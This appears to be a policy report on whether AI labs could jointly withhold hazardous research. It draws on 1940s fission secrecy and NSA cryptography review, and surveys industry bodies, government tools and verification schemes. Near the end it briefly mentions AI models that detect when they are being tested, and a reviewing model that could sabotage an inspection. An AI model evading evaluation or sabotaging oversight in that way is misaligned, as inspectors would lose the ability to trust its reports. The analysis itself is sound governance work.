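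| Who had to agree | Laboratories in at least four countries | American editors and authors |
| Credit | Dated manuscripts, printed later | Dated manuscripts, printed later |
| Who could read withheld papers | Cooperating laboratories | A limited number of researchers |
| Political situation | War likely | France collapsing |

Breit's 1940 plan was probably easier to accept because it preserved scientists' credit for their discoveries. Glenn Seaborg's team sent the *Physical Review* two letters about its discovery of plutonium, and according to Inference (2021), the details stayed out of print until after the war. But Szilard had offered nearly the same protection in 1939 and recruited the same editor, so neither the protection nor the editor explains why Breit succeeded.

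The war seems to have mattered more. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". The war had also stopped the French and British from publishing, so Breit didn't need Joliot's consent. And a committee of the National Research Council could speak for American science, which Szilard couldn't.

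Relying on journals helped because Breit could reach authors through a few editors. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office. The figure of 237 journals shows that the method could also work in fields without one dominant journal, at least in wartime.

### Papers that slipped through, and a silence that gave itself away

In June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published a letter reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces a new element, neptunium. Producing neptunium was the first step toward the plutonium in Turner's withheld paper, but McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication, which helped Breit win support for his committee.

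The committee couldn't control foreign journals. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Cambridge to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need, and arrived at 10 kilograms. Holloway says that Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper.

The silence was also easy to notice. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books noted that it is unclear whether his letter made much difference. A Soviet agent had already passed on a British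 report that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin ordered a modest research project that September.

Espionage revealed far more about the American bomb project than any missing papers did. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of the project's technical material to the Soviet Union, though Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb within a few years without that material.

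Smyth called Breit's arrangement very successful and stressed that it was purely voluntary. But most physicists soon went into war work, so the committee had few papers left to review. Self-censorship also turned "surprisingly quickly" into government control over publication, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in World Beyond War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*.

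### Cryptography

Cryptographers later tried a peacetime version. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing powerful new encryption methods, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. The government could also force researchers to keep their work secret. In 1978 it issued a secrecy order for an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, had invented, and threatened him with a fine and prison if he disclosed how it worked. It withdrew the order after protests.

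The dispute led to a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. Its *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) set out a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. Dissatisfied authors could go to a five-member panel, with two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to comply, even after the panel's review.

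*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that about 46 papers had gone through the system by 1982. The NSA objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of its authors seem to have cooperated, though Wallerstein gives no count of those who didn't. Submitting a paper also carried little delay or risk for authors, since the review ran alongside the journal's own and the NSA rarely objected. Cooperation might have been weaker if the agency had tried to stop half the papers.

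Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, as had more or less happened with fission. The NSA instead worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through. The arrangement didn't end the quarrel, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still listed NSA review of conference material among the causes of conflict with academics.

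### How AI companies compare

Breit needed the cooperation of journal editors, who already had the papers. AI companies can put papers on their own websites, so no editor can stop them. Each company can review its own work, as Google DeepMind does, but its reviewers don't see what other labs are holding back. McMillan and Abelson didn't recognise the danger in their own result, but somebody who had read Turner's unpublished paper could have. A reviewer able to spot such dangers in AI research would need to see several companies' secret methods, which those companies are trying hardest to hide from one another.

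In 1940, American physicists wanted to keep their results from a common adversary, Germany, but were happy for trusted colleagues to read them. Frontier labs compete with one another, so they would be much less willing to circulate withheld research. They could therefore end up with the secrecy of 1940 without the cooperation that made it tolerable.

The physicists who withheld papers under Breit's arrangement had a reason to do so for as long as the war lasted. Companies don't need a war to withhold research, because they profit from doing so. But companies seeking profit protect their valuable methods, which aren't always the dangerous ones. A company might hide a harmless trick that cuts its training costs and publish a hazardous result that impresses customers. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, a company that falls behind may also gain by publishing.

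An agreement to withhold research has to include everyone who has the secret. Breit's system could work within one country because the war had already stopped most publication elsewhere. An agreement among American AI companies would be closer to the situation in 1939, with DeepSeek, like Joliot, able to publish what the others withheld. It might still protect a method that no outsider had found.

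Credit for withheld work is probably the easiest condition to reproduce. Companies could deposit dated manuscripts with a third party and publish them later. AI methods go out of date quickly, so researchers might not have to wait as long as the physicists did. But an unreleased paper does little to help a researcher find a new job, and a company may never want to release it. Szilard's idea of paying young scientists for their silence is more practical in AI, where the leading companies already pay very high salaries.

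The NSA had few papers to review, from only a few dozen researchers, and it understood their work. Wallerstein doubted that other fields met these conditions. AI research is far larger, and a committee that tried to review all of it would soon fall behind. A narrower rule, perhaps covering only methods that greatly improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, would be more manageable but also more conspicuous. If several companies suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, a rival could draw the same kind of inference as Flerov. General silence about training reveals less, because nobody can tell which missing paper matters.

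## What do AI companies already coordinate through industry bodies?

Six large AI companies exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that is the closest thing the industry has to Breit's committee. They don't have to make this information public, but unlike Breit's committee, the Forum doesn't decide what anyone may publish. There is no public evidence that its members have agreed to withhold research from everyone else.

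### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The members fund it, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models are risky, publish guidelines for managing the risks, and show that it can develop or deploy such models. It must also fund the Forum's work for at least three years and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release.

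Several important developers don't belong to the Forum, including Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. SpaceX and Nvidia aren't members either, though CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists both as signatories of the White House Accord. Several Chinese models would probably meet the Forum's capability test for membership, which counts a model as frontier if it beats every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four to seven months on most tests. Their developers may find the safety conditions harder to meet, or they may never have applied.

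### The March 2025 agreement

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. If Anthropic finds one that works on Claude, OpenAI can check whether it also works on ChatGPT.
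- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab that catches hackers probing its servers could pass on the internet addresses they used.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A lab might warn the others that its newest model can carry out a cyberattack without human help.

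The third category comes closest to capability research, but a lab can report what its model does without explaining how it trained the model. Rivals still learn from the report that the ability is achievable.

The members also agreed to limit how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, safety testing and safety research, and describes all of them as serving safety or security. These limits should make a lab more willing to reveal a weakness to a competitor. But one permitted use is generating artificial training data to fix safety gaps, and training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. The lab that supplied the information would find it hard to tell the two effects apart.

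By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In its May brief, the Forum credited the exchange with concrete improvements to members' safety and security.

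That is the Forum's own assessment. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange findings or whether one company supplies most of them. It also hasn't published the agreement's text, so outsiders don't know whether members face any penalty for misusing information or for reading others' contributions without offering any.

### How sharing could support restriction

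As the Forum describes it, the agreement doesn't stop a member from publishing its own findings. In some early exchanges, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. But the Forum also describes the exchange as confidential, so members probably can't publish what they learn from one another. A lab that had independently found a flaw another member shared might then hesitate to publish it, in case the others thought it had broken a confidence.

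A group like this could make it easier for labs to agree to withhold research. In the example of labs A, B and C, which each discover the same hazardous method, A can't ask whether the others have it without hinting at it. If each lab described its dangerous findings to a trusted person at the Forum, that person could tell A that two others had the method, and all three could discuss whether to withhold it. They could also pool their estimates of the danger, so that the most optimistic lab no longer decided for everyone.

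The Forum could also exclude a lab that published something the others had agreed to withhold. Exclusion would most hurt labs that rely on the others' findings, which are likely to be those that are behind and so have the most to gain from publishing. But since members may use the shared information only for safety, losing access to it would do a lab little commercial harm.

Sharing can also make a secret harder to keep. If each lab that knows a hazardous finding has an independent 2% chance of making it public, a lab that tells the other five members raises the chance of a leak from 2% to about 11% (1 − 0.98^6). A group that shares hazardous findings therefore needs a firm rule against passing them on, or it should share only the defence.

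The Forum plans to develop tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly", which could leave outsiders knowing less. Six companies might then have the best tests for dangerous biological knowledge, while start-ups and university laboratories use poorer ones. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with other frontier companies, but that wouldn't help university laboratories.

Governments might not learn of a danger either. The Frontier Model Forum advises against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The worry is reasonable, but following this advice could leave six competitors aware of an alarming near miss that no regulator had heard of. The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, though it is exploring voluntary sharing with governments.

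### Acting together against copying

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals that train on their models' answers without permission. A longer version of the report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

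Sharing information should help because a copier can spread its requests across several companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a copier uses three companies and each has an independent 40% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%, and any company that notices can warn the others. Cybersecurity firms routinely share information about attackers for the same reason.

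The companies' motives are partly commercial. One person familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. There is also a safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that a copier may reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies haven't shown how much of Chinese labs' progress depends on copying.

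This is the closest the labs are known to have come to collective secrecy. They are jointly closing one route by which rivals catch up, though they aren't withholding papers. If the companies can block much of the copying, each gains time whether or not it publishes less. They don't have to use that time for safety work, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests they promised to.

The cooperation is still limited. According to Bloomberg's sources, the companies are unsure how much antitrust guidance allows them to share. Their cooperation so far suggests that companies coordinate more easily when they all want the same thing and the target is outside the group. An agreement not to publish would be harder because each company would have to give something up.

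### Direct exchanges between labs

Labs can also work with one another directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual accuracy test, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

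This exchange left the public better informed, because each company published findings about its rival that the rival might not have published itself. Neither had to reveal how it trained its models. But the exchange covered only models already on sale, and a rival's progress is hardest to judge while its models are still internal. Each company also chose which findings to publish, and a lab that hopes to repeat the exchange has some reason to soften its criticism.

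### Do private channels replace publication?

The argument for private channels is that companies would often otherwise share nothing. A company's lawyers might block a paper that describes an unfixed flaw in its product, but allow its researchers to tell five other companies that probably have the same flaw. Those companies can then protect hundreds of millions of users without revealing the flaw to attackers, which might provide most of the benefit of publication.

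The objection is that once a lab has told its peers, it may feel it has done its duty. Its researchers also lose their best argument for publishing, which is that other labs need to know. Outsiders can't check a finding they haven't seen, so if all six companies share what Kantrowitz called a cherished error, such as a mistaken belief that a safeguard works, nobody else can correct them.

There is little evidence either way. The Financial Times reported Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules in the same spring that Google signed the sharing agreement, but the reported reason was competition, and nobody has linked the two. In Wan and colleagues' transparency index, all five Forum members scored in both 2024 and 2025 became less transparent, but so did Mistral, which isn't a member and fell furthest. The index also wouldn't detect an unpublished jailbreak. The Forum itself still publishes,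 and had released 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. Most of these give general guidance, so they don't replace papers by the members' own researchers.

The answer probably depends on what the labs are sharing:

- A list of hackers' internet addresses has little scientific value, so the public loses almost nothing if it stays private.
- A jailbreak should be private until the companies have fixed it. After that, outside researchers can learn from it, and the reason for secrecy is mostly gone.
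- The existence of a dangerous capability is something governments and the public need to know about, even if the details of how to elicit it stay private.
- A safety method usually has no good reason to be private, unless it also makes models more capable.

A private channel is therefore most useful as a stage before publication. The Forum hasn't said whether its members ever have to publish what they share, or whether anyone checks if old material is still sensitive.

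### From publication norms to a standards authority

The Partnership on AI, an earlier non-profit body that includes companies, universities and charities, began working on how risky research should be published after OpenAI restricted GPT-2. In 2021 it published six recommendations. It asked researchers to describe the harm their work might do, laboratories to consider harm earlier in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately.

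The Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations relied on labs continuing to submit their work to conferences, where reviewers could ask about its dangers. That was a reasonable expectation at the time, but a report that a company publishes on its own website doesn't go through outside review. The Partnership also didn't specify which methods were too dangerous to publish, so two careful labs could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

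The newest body is supposed to be stronger than the earlier ones. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it is modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

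Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to sources who spoke to The Information, as relayed in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. None of these functions concerns research papers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for industry coordination that month, but on pacing.

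Like the Forum, the authority would probably leave out some developers at first. The Information's sources didn't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will keep competitors, especially open-source ones, from having a say in the standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much.

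### What a joint publication standard would need

None of these bodies has a rule about which research its members must withhold. A workable rule would need a narrow list of hazards, someone to apply it, an end date for each restriction and a plan for non-members.

The list should probably describe what a method would let readers do that they can't do already. The Forum has started to judge jailbreaks this way. Its draft scale, published in November 2026, gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The same test would exclude a hacking method that criminals can already buy, but it might include a method that lets a small group with modest hardware train a model to break into well-defended systems.

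Many of the most powerful methods are general. The reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 improves a model's mathematics and coding, and a model that codes better will probably also be better at finding flaws in other people's code. A list narrow enough to be manageable would miss such methods, but it still seems better than a broad one because members could explain every entry to an outsider. Including general methods would cover much of the labs' most valuable research and make the standard look like a pact among the leading companies to keep newcomers out. Even a narrow agreement could raise antitrust questions.

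If the Forum's board reviewed papers, a company's rivals would be judging its secret methods, because the board is made up of members' representatives. Independent reviewers would be better, perhaps with a ban on working for any lab for a year or two afterwards. They would also see several labs' work at once, so they could notice when two papers that look harmless separately are dangerous together. To limit delay, their review could run alongside the journal's own, as it did in the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers, and the lab could publish if the reviewers missed a deadline.

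The reviewers' voting rule matters as much as their independence. A majority vote would rarely release a harmful paper, but a rule that let any one reviewer veto a paper would also block most good ones, as in the earlier example of five labs. A veto makes sense only if the harm from one bad paper far outweighs the benefit of a good one, which is another reason to keep the list narrow.

Each restriction should expire unless the reviewers renew it. If five labs know a method and each has a 10% chance per year of letting it out, the chance that it is still secret is 77% after six months, 59% after a year and 35% after two years. While a restriction lasts, researchers get no public credit and outside defenders can't prepare. A first term of six months would fit these numbers and the usual lag of open-weight models behind the frontier.

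The standard could also require labs to publish a restricted method when the restriction expires. This would discourage a company from calling a commercial secret a hazard, since it would have to disclose the secret later. But a company could avoid the review by never trying to publish the method, so the standard would apply only to research that labs wanted to publish.

The publication standard would be hardest to extend to non-members, as Szilard found with Joliot. A university group couldn't join the Forum because it can't commit to three years of funding, so the standard would need a separate, free way for outsiders to take part. Any researcher could submit a paper for review and receive a dated record of the discovery, like the one Szilard offered. Some would decline, and DeepSeek would have little reason to send its unpublished methods to a panel that its American competitors had set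 up.

Members would therefore need a rule for what happens when an outsider publishes first. The simplest rule is that the restriction ends at once and members release whatever they know about defending against the method. Reviewers should also estimate at the outset how many non-members are likely to find the method within six months. If several are, a restriction would achieve little, and members would do better to spend the time preparing defences.

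## How could governments make a restriction common to all labs?

A publication standard run by a few companies can't bind a university, a start-up or DeepSeek, but a government can impose rules on everyone within its borders, including companies that would never have joined the standard. No government has publicly ordered AI labs in general to stop publishing capability methods, but several have tools that could restrict some of this publishing. These range from promises that carry no penalty if broken to licences backed by criminal law.

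### Promises to the US government

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter, asked the US government to act on the speed of AI development, but the letter was not binding.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 went further, because the companies made commitments of their own. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it has four layers:

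- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

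The Accord's signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two labs could both comply without producing comparable results. The Accord also sets no penalties.

None of the four layers concerns research papers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". That promise could cover a joint rule on hazardous publications, but the signatories haven't announced one. The text also says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology evolves.

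The government has since added dates. According to CNA, officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The most a company risks by missing a date is embarrassment.

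The audits might make labs put more effort into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much this could help if labs remained free to race. In the model's main scenario, a rule that raised the share of computing power every racing lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. If labs coordinated their speed, the chance would be about 4%. These figures are about pacing and depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a common rule on safety checks could not replace a common rule on speed.

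### Telling the government before publishing

A more relevant precedent for withholding research came from cryptography in late 2026. Anthropic found that an unreleased model could help attack lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that includes some designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Before publishing, the company shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

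A few days later, three American security agencies said that more than one AI company had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies backed the government's advice to upgrade encryption. The chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the five, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important but that "we can't give you all the details yet" (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

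Several competing companies apparently know something that they are keeping from the public for now, with the government's knowledge. This is probably the closest AI companies have come to coordinated restriction so far. It looks like an easy case because the companies all rely on the same encryption, all lose if criminals break it, and don't have to give up a product or a training method.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and keeping an attack secret now won't protect those messages once someone else finds it. The NSA also breaks codes, so it might prefer that flaws in other countries' systems stay unfixed. A government that receives dangerous findings from every lab needs outside supervision for the same reason that an industry panel does.

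### Export controls and the published-information exclusion

Export control is the strongest tool the US government has used on frontier models. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. Wilfully violating these rules is a crime.

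But the regulations mostly don't apply to information that anyone may read and pass on. If the department put a training method on its control list, a lab would need a licence to explain the method to some of its own foreign employees, but it could still post a paper describing it on a public website. Export controls can therefore stop labs from sharing secrets selectively, but not from publishing them. The department writes these regulations, so it could try to narrow the exclusion, but it would then run into the free-speech problems described below.

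A January 2025 rule had the same gap. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. Weights that a company had already published were exempt, so the rule restrained only companies that kept their models closed. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

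In June 2026 the department used a faster method, an export control directive that told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

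The directive shows that the US government can restrict a lab within days and without a new law. But it restricted only access to finished models, so Anthropic could still have published a paper on how it trained them. It also applied to only one lab. Officials could create something close to a common rule among American companies by sending every frontier lab the same instruction. They would have to choose the recipients one by one, though, and any lab they overlooked would gain customers from the rest.

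### Secrecy orders and free speech

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application that might harm national security, as it did with Davida's in 1978. The law applies only when someone files for a patent, so it doesn't cover a lab that keeps its training recipe as a trade secret or one that posts a paper without filing.

The Atomic Energy Act sets a much broader rule for nuclear weapons. Information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Lawyers call this "born secret". Congress could in principle write a similar law for some AI methods, such as a way to train a model that designs pathogens, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be an obstacle to a broad one.

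American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Eight years later a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether "born secret" is constitutional. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is also protected speech.

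The *Progressive* case is another example of the unilateralist's curse. The government's court order against one publisher became useless once a second publisher printed similar information.

The government has more freedom to restrict publication when people agree to the restrictions in return for something. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writings for review before publishing them. Officials could ask for similar terms from labs that want defence contracts or access to classified information. But a lab could decline, so the restriction would cover only labs that wanted government work.

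### Laws that require disclosure

Other laws require labs to disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports.

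These laws require almost no disclosure of capability methods, so a lab could obey both without ever explaining how it trained a model. SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, provided it describes the kind of material removed and why. A government rule against publishing hazardous methods could therefore coexist with SB 53, but a rule against publishing test results would undercut it.

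Disclosure laws can also help labs coordinate their pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals find it harder to slow down together when each can hide a new AI model inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps those summaries confidential, so rivals don't see them, but at least one outside body knows something about the models in internal use.

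The European Union's AI Act relies more on private disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process and computing power, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must protect trade secrets. The public receives a summary of the training data and little else about how the developer built the model.

A regulator that had read every lab's file could tell when several labs had the same hazardous method, which the labs can't easily find out from one another. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. But the AI Office can request documents to check compliance with the Act, not to stop a paper from being published. To block publication, it would need a new legal power and staff with enough expertise to notice a dangerous method in a long technical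 file.

### What inspectors could check

A paper published online in breach of a ban is easy to detect because anyone can see it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses open scientific literature to help detect secret nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for AI. They would have more trouble with anonymous leaks and private conversations between labs.

Checking whether labs are still doing the research is much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, addresses this problem. It assumes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, under which some capability research would be illegal, and leaves open which research that would be. Such a ban goes well beyond withholding results, but governments would need something like it if they wanted to control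 the pace of research as well as keep results secret.

Scher considers three types of violator: a state with a secret project, a known lab such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or small groups working without permission. Inspectors would start with two advantages. Probably only tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward, and a group needs a lot of computing power to find out which ideas matter, because many that work in small experiments fail at scale.

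The early experiments are much easier to hide. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight of these chips can perform that many operations in about a day and a half at full speed, and training R1 took roughly 4,000 times as many. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

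The 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue fall into four groups:

| What they target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, short-notice inspections | A small, well-guarded project may never attract suspicion |
| Labs that have declared themselves | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication | Staff could do the forbidden work elsewhere |
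| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, scanning what models write | Undeclared chips escape |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Guarding weights, data and algorithms | Delays a covert project but can't show that it has stopped |

Prepublication review is the mechanism closest to Breit's committee. Labs would send results to the inspecting body, which might use automated classifiers to speed up its work. Scher also proposes that labs register their research plans in advance. Registration would mainly catch accidental violations, but a lab that skipped it would find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

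AI systems would do much of the inspecting. One could read all of a lab's code and tell human inspectors only that a certain file contains a new training algorithm. This might make competitors more willing to accept inspection, but inspectors would have to confirm that the review covers all the code and that nobody has tricked the reviewing model. The model itself might also sabotage the review.

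Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that shouldn't occur if computing power and research are both frozen. But researchers can't predict very well how a given change in training will affect a model's abilities, and some models can now detect when they are being tested, so Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

### Secret data centres

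Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A covert team could use it to run experiments and AI models that do the research themselves.

The danger of covert projects grows as models improve. Such a project now needs scarce human experts, any of whom might report it. Once AI systems can do the research, it may need only chips and a handful of people, which leaves fewer potential informants. Scher suggests rewarding informants with cash, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The offer could include asylum for the informant's family.

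A secret project might still need monitored chips. Suppose a team finds a better training method on a small hidden cluster. To build a powerful model, it would want far more computing power, and the largest clusters would be under inspection. If inspectors check the code of every large training run there for unfamiliar methods, the team can't use its discovery without being caught. This check fails if the hidden data centre is large enough for the final run.

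This check would require each lab to give inspectors a list of its existing secret methods. Inspectors can recognise a new method only if they know the old ones, including any a lab found before the agreement and never published. Without the list, a lab could pass off new work as something it had been doing for years. The kind of documentation the EU already requires would give inspectors a starting point, so private disclosure to regulators now would make a later slowdown easier to verify.

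Scher favours whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for finding covert projects. For declared labs, he prefers automated code review and automated scanning of what models write. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin quickly, but many methods of monitoring chips still need a lot of research. The rankings are an informal judgement, and Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

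A legal restriction could work partly because most people obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this speculative. The pace of progress might fall less sharply. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles its pace. If the same relationship held for total effort, 10% of the effort would produce 32% of the former pace, and 1% would produce 10%.

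Governments may not use the inspection powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever demanded one. A government may not want to accuse a powerful rival and then find nothing. The tools that could expose a secret AI project could also help a repressive government monitor its critics or shut down legitimate research, which Scher considers a major risk.

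### Could China take part?

A common rule would need fewer governments than most treaties do. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so an agreement between the two would cover nearly all frontier labs.

China's commerce ministry said the US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control,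 and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims involves withholding research or slowing development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump said the same week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

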